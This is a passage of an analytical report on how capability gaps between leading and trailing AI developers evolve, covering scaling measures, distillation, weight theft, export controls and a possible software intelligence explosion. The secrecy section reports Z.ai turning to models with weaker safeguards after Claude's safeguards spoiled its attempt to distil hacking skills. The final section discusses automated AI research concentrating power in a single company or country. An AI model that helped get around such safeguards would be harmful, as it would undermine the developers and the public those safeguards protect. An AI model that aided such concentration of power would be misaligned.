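Diminishing returns alone are not enough to close a gap. Even when capability is a sublinear function of compute, so that doubling compute less than doubles capability, the leader can still pull further ahead every year. Nearly all the unbounded measures researchers use grow faster than log log C. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the capability scale in Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* work rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, which puts it among the mighty measures.

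The result does not depend much on how fast compute grows. Fogelson and colleagues prove that a measure that is meek under exponential growth is also meek if compute grows only as a power of time, such as t² for the follower and t³ for the leader, although convergence then takes longer.

### The same models on two measures

Error rate and task length show how a gap can close and widen at once. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The longest task that the model completes half the time then has about

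n ≈ 0.69 / ε

steps. Say the leader's model makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and the follower's on 1%. The difference in error rate is 0.9 percentage points, and the models can handle tasks of about 690 and 69 steps. Some years later the leader's error rate is 0.001% and the follower's is 0.1%. The difference in error rate has shrunk to a tenth of a percentage point. But the leader's model can now handle about 69,000 steps and the follower's 690, so it has gone from ten times as many steps to a hundred times as many.

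Error rates fall slowly as compute grows. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponent, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, and dividing it by ten takes almost three million times as much. Engineers call 99% reliability two nines and 99.9% three nines. At the growth rates in the model, the leader would add a nine about every 5.6 years and the follower every 10.9 years. A user who needs only 99.9% reliability will eventually be satisfied with either AI model, but one who needs as many nines as possible will always prefer the leader's.

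Fogelson and colleagues applied the same idea to METR's data on how long a task AI models can complete. They assumed that leader and follower started level with GPT-4 in March 2023, that the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, and that the follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Their published formulas give these results:

| Years after GPT-4 | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, follower | 50% time horizon, leader | 50% time horizon, follower |
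|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 51% | 29% | 64 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 5 | 96% | 69% | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

After ten years, the follower has almost caught up on one-hour tasks, but the leader's model can do tasks that would take a person about seven years of full-time work, while the follower's can only do tasks that would take less than two weeks. Fogelson and colleagues call these curves stylised estimates, not forecasts. Time horizons have recently been doubling in less than seven months, and a shorter doubling time would make the gap on short tasks narrow sooner and the gap on long tasks widen sooner.

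This has already happened in chess. In a common model of playing strength, each player holds a number of lottery tickets and the winner is the holder of one ticket picked at random. Suppose a human champion has one ticket, a low-compute chess program has 1,000 and a high-compute one has 10,000. The low-compute program beats the champion 99.9% of the time and the high-compute one 99.99%. The difference is negligible for anyone who just wants to beat humans, and Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. But when the two programs play each other, the high-compute one wins 91% of the games, ignoring draws.

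The right measure therefore depends on what the user wants from the model. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the model's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so the cheaper model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will always benefit from the more expensive model. Similarly, the rate at which models misbehave is bounded, but the expected harm is not if each incident does more damage as models become more capable. If the concern is whether a model can do a specific dangerous task at all, the relevant measure is when each actor passes a fixed threshold.

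All these measures describe one model working on one task. A leader can also use its compute to run more copies, and as long as there is useful work for them, the amount of work done rises roughly in proportion to the number of copies. Fogelson and colleagues leave the economics of this for future research. This omission matters a lot for concerns about power, because a leader whose model is hardly better than the follower's could still run a thousand times as many copies.

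### Contests in which only rank pays

In some contests the size of the leader's advantage hardly matters, because the best model gets the entire reward. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. The two models' scores may converge, but the leader's is still slightly higher, so the leader wins every time. Their theorems do not cover such cases, because the payoff depends on several actors' capabilities at once. Pilz and colleagues describe the same problem in financial trading, where being slightly faster than everyone else can be worth a great deal, and in lawsuits, where the aim is to defeat the other side's argument.

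Luck makes a small lead less valuable. In the lottery model of chess, a player with 101 tickets beats a player with 100 only 50.2% of the time. Whether the leader still wins everything when the gap has nearly closed therefore depends on how much chance the contest involves and how often it is repeated. A tiny edge matters little in a single battle with an uncertain outcome, but it adds up for a firm that makes millions of trades a day.

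A leader can also keep the benefits of a capability gap after it closes. Pilz and colleagues mention companies that build their models into products people already use, so that customers stay even when a rival's model is just as good. Early profits can also pay for economies of scale that later entrants can't match.

### The gap widens before it closes

In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the gap widens for 3.3 years after the follower's budget was last enough to train a frontier model. They estimate that $1,000 was last enough in 2017, so the gap for a follower with that budget would have been widest around 2020. A company that froze its training budget at the end of 2026 would fall further behind until the spring of 2030. If the same scaling law still held, its gap would peak at only about 0.024, because a model trained with 10^26 operations is already much closer to the floor.

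In Fogelson and colleagues' curves for one-hour tasks, the gap peaks at 34 percentage points about three and a half years after GPT-4, in autumn 2026. The gap peaks later for longer tasks, so the follower may be catching up on short tasks while falling behind on long ones.

In this model, the follower's lag keeps growing even when its loss gap shrinks. After t years, the follower has the effective compute that the leader had after 0.52t years. It is 4.8 years behind in year 10 and 9.7 years behind in year 20, when the difference in loss has almost disappeared. The open-weight models of 2026 are only a few months behind the leaders, and their lag has not grown steadily, so something other than shared progress and a fixed budget must be keeping them close. Their developers' budgets are not fixed, for example, and they can learn directly from the leaders' models.

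The model has had few direct tests. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best overall scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the best scores among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use. That gap had narrowed considerably by 2025. But when they compared models of a fixed size, as a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. Their formula predicts that the gap for models with seven billion parameters will peak around 2027, so a gap still growing in 2025 is consistent with the formula but doesn't confirm it.

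They had expected followers who only want to run a model to catch up faster. On their slowest estimate, the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, so each year a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large. Training a model nine times as large in the most efficient way takes about 81 times as much compute. The follower therefore gains as if its training compute were growing at least 81-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader. Eventually the follower can afford to run the leader's best model, and the gap disappears if the leader lets others use it.

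### Whether progress is really shared

Gundlach and colleagues assume that better algorithms help everyone equally, which would not quite be true even if all research were public. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small training runs and a lot for large ones. In a made-up example, a new network design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. The transformer is a real example, since its advantage over the older design it replaced grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

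Fogelson and colleagues treat this as equivalent to a higher growth rate in the leader's spending, so it does not change which measures converge in the long run, but it widens the gap in the meantime. A follower with $1,000 may also get much less than the 2.8-fold yearly improvement assumed in the model.

The model also assumes that spending is the leader's only advantage. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws attention to a disclosure by Anthropic that most of its frontier models of 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25, and it came out in 2023. If frontier training runs had grown fivefold a year since then, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, they would have passed 10^27 by now. (One reply to the post points out that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more than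 10^26.)

In the model, slower growth in compute should narrow the gap. But if Anthropic reached the frontier without much more compute, much of its lead probably comes from better algorithms and data. In that case, whether followers can get those algorithms and data matters more than how much they spend, and the last row of the table is a better guide than the first.

### Whether returns have diminished

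In 2025 the evidence seemed to favour diminishing returns. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) observed that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, the largest training runs then known, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute. Later figures from OpenAI are consistent with this, showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

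Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, by contrast, a leader's loss falls by less every year.

The acceleration does not refute the scaling law, though, because the law relates loss to compute and OpenAI's chart relates loss to time. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, readers cannot tell whether each unit of compute now lowers loss by more or OpenAI is using more compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, favours the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and, once it solved the problem, benefited all at once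 from two years of research and a lot of unused compute. The measurements may also be misleading, because OpenAI used a small sample of its own code.

If gw is right, returns may still be diminishing, but leaders do not advance at the smooth rate the model assumes. A gap would then open in bursts, and a follower could seem about to catch up just before the leader moved ahead again.

### Training on new kinds of task

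Gundlach and colleagues' most basic assumption is that the leading and trailing models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. Because that text contains a limited amount to learn, the better model eventually runs out and the weaker one catches up. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems and rewards strengthen the behavior that succeeds. This can teach skills that are not in any human text, and developers can keep inventing harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their analysis applies to such training.

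Loss does not capture these gains, because developers measure it on the model as it was before reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when developers started to focus on reinforcement learning.

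Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress does not show up in loss. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the recent progress in these models came from improvements that loss does not capture, and an argument based on loss applies to at most the other half. It is unknown whether closed models would show the same split.

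Games are the best guide so far to how unlimited practice affects a capability gap. Gundlach and colleagues cite work on board games suggesting that a player whose compute grows exponentially might keep extending its lead, because it can seek out positions its competitors don't know how to handle. They also cite evidence that returns may diminish again once both players are close to perfect play. Simple board games have a perfect strategy that a program can approach. Nobody knows whether the same is true of research, hacking or persuasion, or, if it is, how far today's models are from that limit.

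## How capabilities spread from leaders to followers

Chinese developers have far less compute than the American leaders, yet their models are only a few months behind. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) put together. A shortage of that size ought to cost more than a few months. Suppose a follower knows all of the leader's algorithms but has a tenth of its compute. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by six each year and the leader's own compute stays constant, the follower's lag in years is

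ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3

or about 15 months. If the leader's compute also grows fivefold a year, the denominator becomes ln 30 and the lag is about 8 months. Most of the measured lags are between three and seven.

These inputs are crude. The ratio of ten, for example, compares total spending, and the ratio between individual training runs may be smaller. But the calculation already assumes that the follower has every algorithm, so followers are probably also getting something else from the leaders.

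### Examples, papers and people

The easiest thing for a follower to learn from a leader is that something is possible. OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Several other developers had reasoning models within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. It estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Followers can skip the leader's failed experiments and put all their effort into an approach they know works. A leader can prevent this only by hiding the result, which usually means not selling the model.

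Followers can also learn a leader's methods from published papers. The R1 paper describes how DeepSeek turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model without showing it any examples of reasoning (Beren, 2026, *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*). Anyone could read the paper for free the day it appeared, but using the method takes longer. Epoch AI allows about three months for a new training run, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders also read followers' papers, so publication narrows a gap only if the follower learns more from it than the leader does.

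Staff who change employers bring unwritten knowledge with them. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law can protect specific information, but Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that they do not stop people from using their general skills and methods in a new job. This transfer takes only as long as a job change and costs a salary, which favours rich employers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people leave the leaders for smaller companies, such as the French developer Mistral, but job changes probably narrow the gaps between American companies more than the gap between America and China. Meta's hiring spree for its Superintelligence Labs tests how much a follower can gain by paying for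 talent, but in April 2026 Epoch AI thought it was too early to judge the result.

### Released weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download the finished model. Pilz and colleagues point out that this lets other actors skip the investment in training.

In 2026 this channel often ran from China to the United States. On 15 July, the day before the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the American company Thinking Machines released a model called Inkling. Thinking Machines had used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of Inkling's training data, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The American coding company Cursor had also used Kimi to help build its agent, Composer 2. The Chinese models are also cheap. In July a million output tokens cost $15 from K3, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from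 DeepSeek V4, compared with $50 from Claude Fable 5.

A developer can close this channel by keeping its next model private, and several have changed their minds about whether to do so. Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by early 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Governments could also forbid open releases. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

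### Distillation

In distillation, a follower trains its own model on a large number of outputs from a stronger model, which transfers some of the stronger model's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it with a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were distilling their models. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, which recounts the accusations, doubts that anyone can stop the practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

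A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September with much larger numbers. It covers seven Chinese developers, including these five:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What the developer gained, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering and long tasks, for its Qwen models |
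| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Reasoning, for its Kimi models |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Reasoning |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Reasoning data for its GLM models, and grading of their answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Cleaner training data from its own users' coding sessions |

DeepSeek's count in February had been 150,000. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the counts can't be ranked because they cover such different periods.

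Also in September, three US agencies called distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*). They said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. In July, OpenAI's president had said it was too early to tell whether K3 had learned from OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

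China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In September it called the agencies' claims groundless and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*).

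The agencies give inconsistent dates. They say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but one of the models they list, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025. Anthropic's logs are better evidence of large-scale distillation, although they cannot show how much it improved the resulting models.

### How much distillation helps

Distillation needs little data. Epoch AI reports that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Even at Fable 5's list price, 100 billion tokens of output would cost $5 million, a small fraction of a frontier developer's budget.

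How much ability a follower gains from distillation depends on the size of its model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The largest of the Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. This roughly matches the calculation at the start of the section. Effective compute grows sixfold a year, so a follower six months behind trails the leader by a factor of about 2.4. If it has a tenth of the leader's compute, it must have gained a factor of about four by other means.

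Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks outsiders overrate distillation. Beren says developers use a stronger model's answers mainly to give their own models a start, and that most of the improvement then comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Distilled data doesn't help at that stage, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. The hard part is building a large and varied set of problems that the model can't cheat on, and each developer has to do that itself. Beren therefore expects that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese progress much.

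The timing of Kimi K3 is consistent with Beren's account. Fable 5 came out about five weeks before K3, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only late in training. A few weeks of good data at the end might still improve a model noticeably.

The White House said in April 2026 that models distilled without permission perform worse than the originals and only seem comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Both could be right, because a follower that combines distillation with its own reinforcement learning could overtake the leader in one area and still be behind in most others.

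### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, whereas distillation produces only an imitation. The theft needs no training compute and could be done in hours. Stolen methods take longer to use, but they may be more valuable in the long run because they also help build the next model.

The public examples of leaks and theft date from 2023. Someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA that March, after Meta had shared them with researchers, and an intruder stole details of OpenAI's technology. The American accusations of 2026 described above are about model outputs, not stolen weights. The lack of newer public examples may mean that the leaders protect their weights well, that distillation is easier, or that nobody has noticed or disclosed a theft. Only the developer can block this channel directly, by securing its computers and vetting its staff.

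### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. With fewer chips, Chinese developers cannot train models as large, run as many experiments or serve as many customers, so the controls should lengthen their lag behind the leading developers.

China's lag behind the United States has not clearly grown. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts the best American model ahead of the best Chinese one on Epoch AI's capabilities index by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, an American lead of 5. The United States had chip controls in force throughout. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that the capability gap has followed the overall compute gap, which has stayed about the same.

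This doesn't show that the controls have failed, because the lag might have been shorter without them. Anthropic argues that much of the improvement in Chinese models came from distilling American ones, which hides the controls' effect and leads people to conclude that chips don't matter. It adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. The argument is plausible, though Anthropic has an interest in making it, because it sells the models in question and has long supported export controls. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If that is true, Kimi K3 is evidence that Chinese developers can get around the controls rather than that they can do without the chips.

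The controls explain only part of the compute gap. Abiri reports that private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion in China, so Chinese developers would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Abiri considers the controls weak and cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. But because the study covers chip companies, it provides little evidence about how far behind Chinese AI models are.

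On the 2026 evidence, export controls have probably kept the lag somewhat longer than it would otherwise have been, though nobody has measured by how much. The effect could grow. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips each. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may already be widening, and Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, the gap will depend on chip smuggling, how much computing Chinese companies can rent abroad and how quickly China learns to make its own chips.

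### Secrecy and restricted release

Keeping algorithms secret seems to work only partly. Followers reproduced reasoning models within months, but they still have to find out for themselves which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy the leaders' methods.

A leader can also limit who may use a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, and has seen no attempts to distil it or its successor, Mythos 5. Safeguards on public models can help too. Z.ai tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. One company's restrictions therefore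 achieve little if a competitor sells a similar model with weaker safeguards.

Restricted release also did not preserve the lead for long. Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Mythos Preview came out about four months before GLM-5.3, which fits Epoch's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag. Z.ai apparently reached that level without distilling Mythos.

### Whether any lead is durable

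Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the speed of diffusion to argue against deregulation. Some governments and companies want to drop safety rules so that their country can win the AI race. Abiri writes that this makes sense only if moving faster produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase. By contrast, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* presents deregulation as one way to secure American dominance. It compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which left some countries far richer than others.

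Abiri's main evidence is that the best American and Chinese models converged on benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them, the American lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a mathematics test. Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper computing, open research, staff mobility and weak export controls.

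The figures for the two tests are weak evidence, because both tests have a ceiling. The end date, February 2025, also matters, because it came just after DeepSeek released R1, when the American lead on Epoch's index was the smallest in SCSP's series. By November the lead had tripled. All of these comparisons cover only released models.

The evidence suggests that individual capabilities don't stay exclusive for long. But the leader can keep its position, as the large investor does in Pilz and colleagues' example. American companies had the best models in September 2023 and still had them in December 2026.

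Abiri expects leads to last months rather than decades, but accepts that trading safety for speed might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits. The dispute is therefore about what a leader could do in those months.

### Using a model, building one and running many copies

A follower can have access to a strong model without being able to build one, and can have the model itself without enough hardware to make much use of it. The channels through which capabilities spread differ in whether they provide access, the model itself, the ability to build one, or the hardware to run it.

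| Channel | Use of the model | Ability to build the next one | Compute to run many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid public service | Yes, while the seller allows it | Little | Rented from the seller |
| Released or stolen weights | Yes, for good | Some | No |
| Distillation | An imitation | Some | No |
| Papers, staff, a rival's example | No | Yes, with enough compute for experiments | No |

Moonshot's customers were an extreme case of having access to a capability without the ability to build it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. These customers were using an American model, and anyone who judged Moonshot's progress by those answers would have overestimated it.

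Having the weights is not enough to build a successor either. Mozilla examined 16 prominent open-weight releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. A company that downloads one can adapt it but can't repeat the training, and without a research programme of its own it has to wait for the next release. Distillation creates a similar dependence. Epoch AI points out that copying a leader mainly helps a follower catch up, and that the follower can overtake the leader only with better ideas of its own or more compute.

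None of the channels supplies chips. The United States has seven to ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, depending on the estimate. If both countries had the same model and used all their hardware to run it, the United States could run seven to ten copies for every copy China ran. Individuals are much further behind. In Mozilla's September figures, the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

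## How automated AI research and withheld models could widen a gap

If a follower stays six months behind a leader for years, the capability gap between them shrinks when the leader's progress slows, stays the same when it is steady, and can grow very large when it speeds up. AI systems that do AI research could speed up the leader's progress. A leader could also lengthen the lag by no longer releasing its best models.

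### One lag, three kinds of progress

Let K(t) be the leader's capability at time t. The follower moves along the same curve d years later, so its capability is K(t − d).

Suppose first that capability grows as a power of time below one, K(t) = t^p with p between 0 and 1. Progress then slows down, and the difference between leader and follower is

t^p − (t − d)^p ≈ p · d · t^(p − 1)

This shrinks towards zero because p − 1 is negative. With p = 1/2 and a lag of half a year, the difference is 0.13 in year 4 and 0.025 in year 100.

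If capability instead doubles every T years, K(t) = 2^(t/T), the ratio between leader and follower is

K(t) / K(t − d) = 2^(d/T)

The ratio does not depend on t. When capability doubles every year, a leader half a year ahead is always 1.41 times as capable.

Finally, growth may itself accelerate towards a finite date F, as in K(t) = 1/(F − t)^k. The ratio is then

K(t) / K(t − d) = [1 + d/(F − t)]^k

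and it grows without limit as the date approaches. With k = 2 and the same half-year lag, the leader is 2.25 times as capable a year before the date, 49 times a month before and 729 times a week before.

No real quantity can become infinite, so a curve of the third kind has to flatten eventually, and the follower can then catch up. The formula describes only the period before that. Accelerating growth should be visible in data on a logarithmic scale, such as Epoch's index. Under steady exponential growth, a six-month lag equals a constant number of points on that scale, but if the growth rate is rising, the same lag equals more points each year.

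### Returns to research effort

Human researchers have done most AI research so far, and their number grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, better software lets a company run more or better automated researchers on the same chips, and they can then improve the software again. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how hard each further improvement is to find.

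In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) call the key quantity r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute.

In the simplest version of the argument, AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and research speed is proportional to software efficiency. To double software efficiency once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). After that doubling, research runs twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

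2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

| r | Successive doublings, if the first takes 12 months | Kind of progress | Effect on a fixed lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 12, 48, 192 months | Square root of time | The difference shrinks |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 months | Exponential | The ratio stays constant |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 months | Accelerates towards a date 41 months away | The ratio grows without limit |

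The dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress is r = 1. (Between 1/2 and 1, capability grows as a power of time above one, so the leader's advantage still increases in absolute terms but becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the total.)

### Forethought's estimates

Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that full automation of AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress from better algorithms and data alone. Davidson and Houlden then estimated how large it would be. Besides r, their model depends on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much researchers duplicate one another's work when more of them work in parallel.

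Forethought guessed in 2025 that an intelligence explosion would have a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. It also guessed that there was a 40% chance of three years' progress in the first four months after full automation of AI research. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, including the contribution of new chips.

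If a leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a four-month lead normally gives it 2.4 times as much effective compute as a follower. If the leader made three years' progress in those four months, it would have about 2,700 times as much, although the follower would still be only four months behind.

Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a million-fold gain in software could mean in practice. A company that began with 30,000 automated researchers, each as good as the top human experts and 30 times as fast, would end up with 30 million superintelligent ones that think 120 times as fast as people. Davidson and Houlden call their own model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

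The kind of intelligence explosion also affects who benefits. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that one driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in a single company or country, since it needs no new factories. An explosion that also depends on AI improving and manufacturing chips would involve many industries and countries, which would spread the benefits more widely. This broader explosion might start more gradually but could still become very fast.

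### Why the loop might not speed up

Automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on compute drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, and a software-only explosion cannot happen. Because this result follows from the model's assumptions, it is not independent evidence against an explosion.

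A milder assumption is that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the AI workforce then speeds up research by a factor of only 1.41, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2 instead of 1. That condition is much harder to meet. It becomes easier if better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which they often do for experiments that consist of training small models.

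A related objection is that some recent algorithmic improvements may help large training runs much more than small ones, and so may have been useful only because companies were also scaling up their compute. In that case, past data would make r look too high. Davidson accepted this objection in November 2026 but thought the effect was small. Davidson argued that companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. Davidson also asked the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

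AI may be unable to automate some research tasks. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but raised the overall pace of AI progress by only 15% to 20%. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

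Ideas also get harder to find. The value of r already includes this effect once AI does all the research, but it matters before then too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that faster research uses up the easy improvements faster. A company whose human workforce grows at the old rate therefore needs more and more help from AI to maintain its new pace. A single jump in productivity would speed up progress only temporarily.

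### Evidence of a speed-up

The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

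Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. If that evidence really would help competitors, keeping it secret also helps preserve Anthropic's lead.

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose better algorithms account for 60% of progress and extra compute for the other 40%. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve

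(2 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 2.7

times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of this, or about 7. After allowing for ideas that have become harder to find, Cotra's very uncertain estimate is 10. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

Other estimates are lower. Kwa (2026), also at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

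Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude had led an estimated 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Two data points six months apart cannot show whether the last tasks will be as easy to hand over to Claude as the first.

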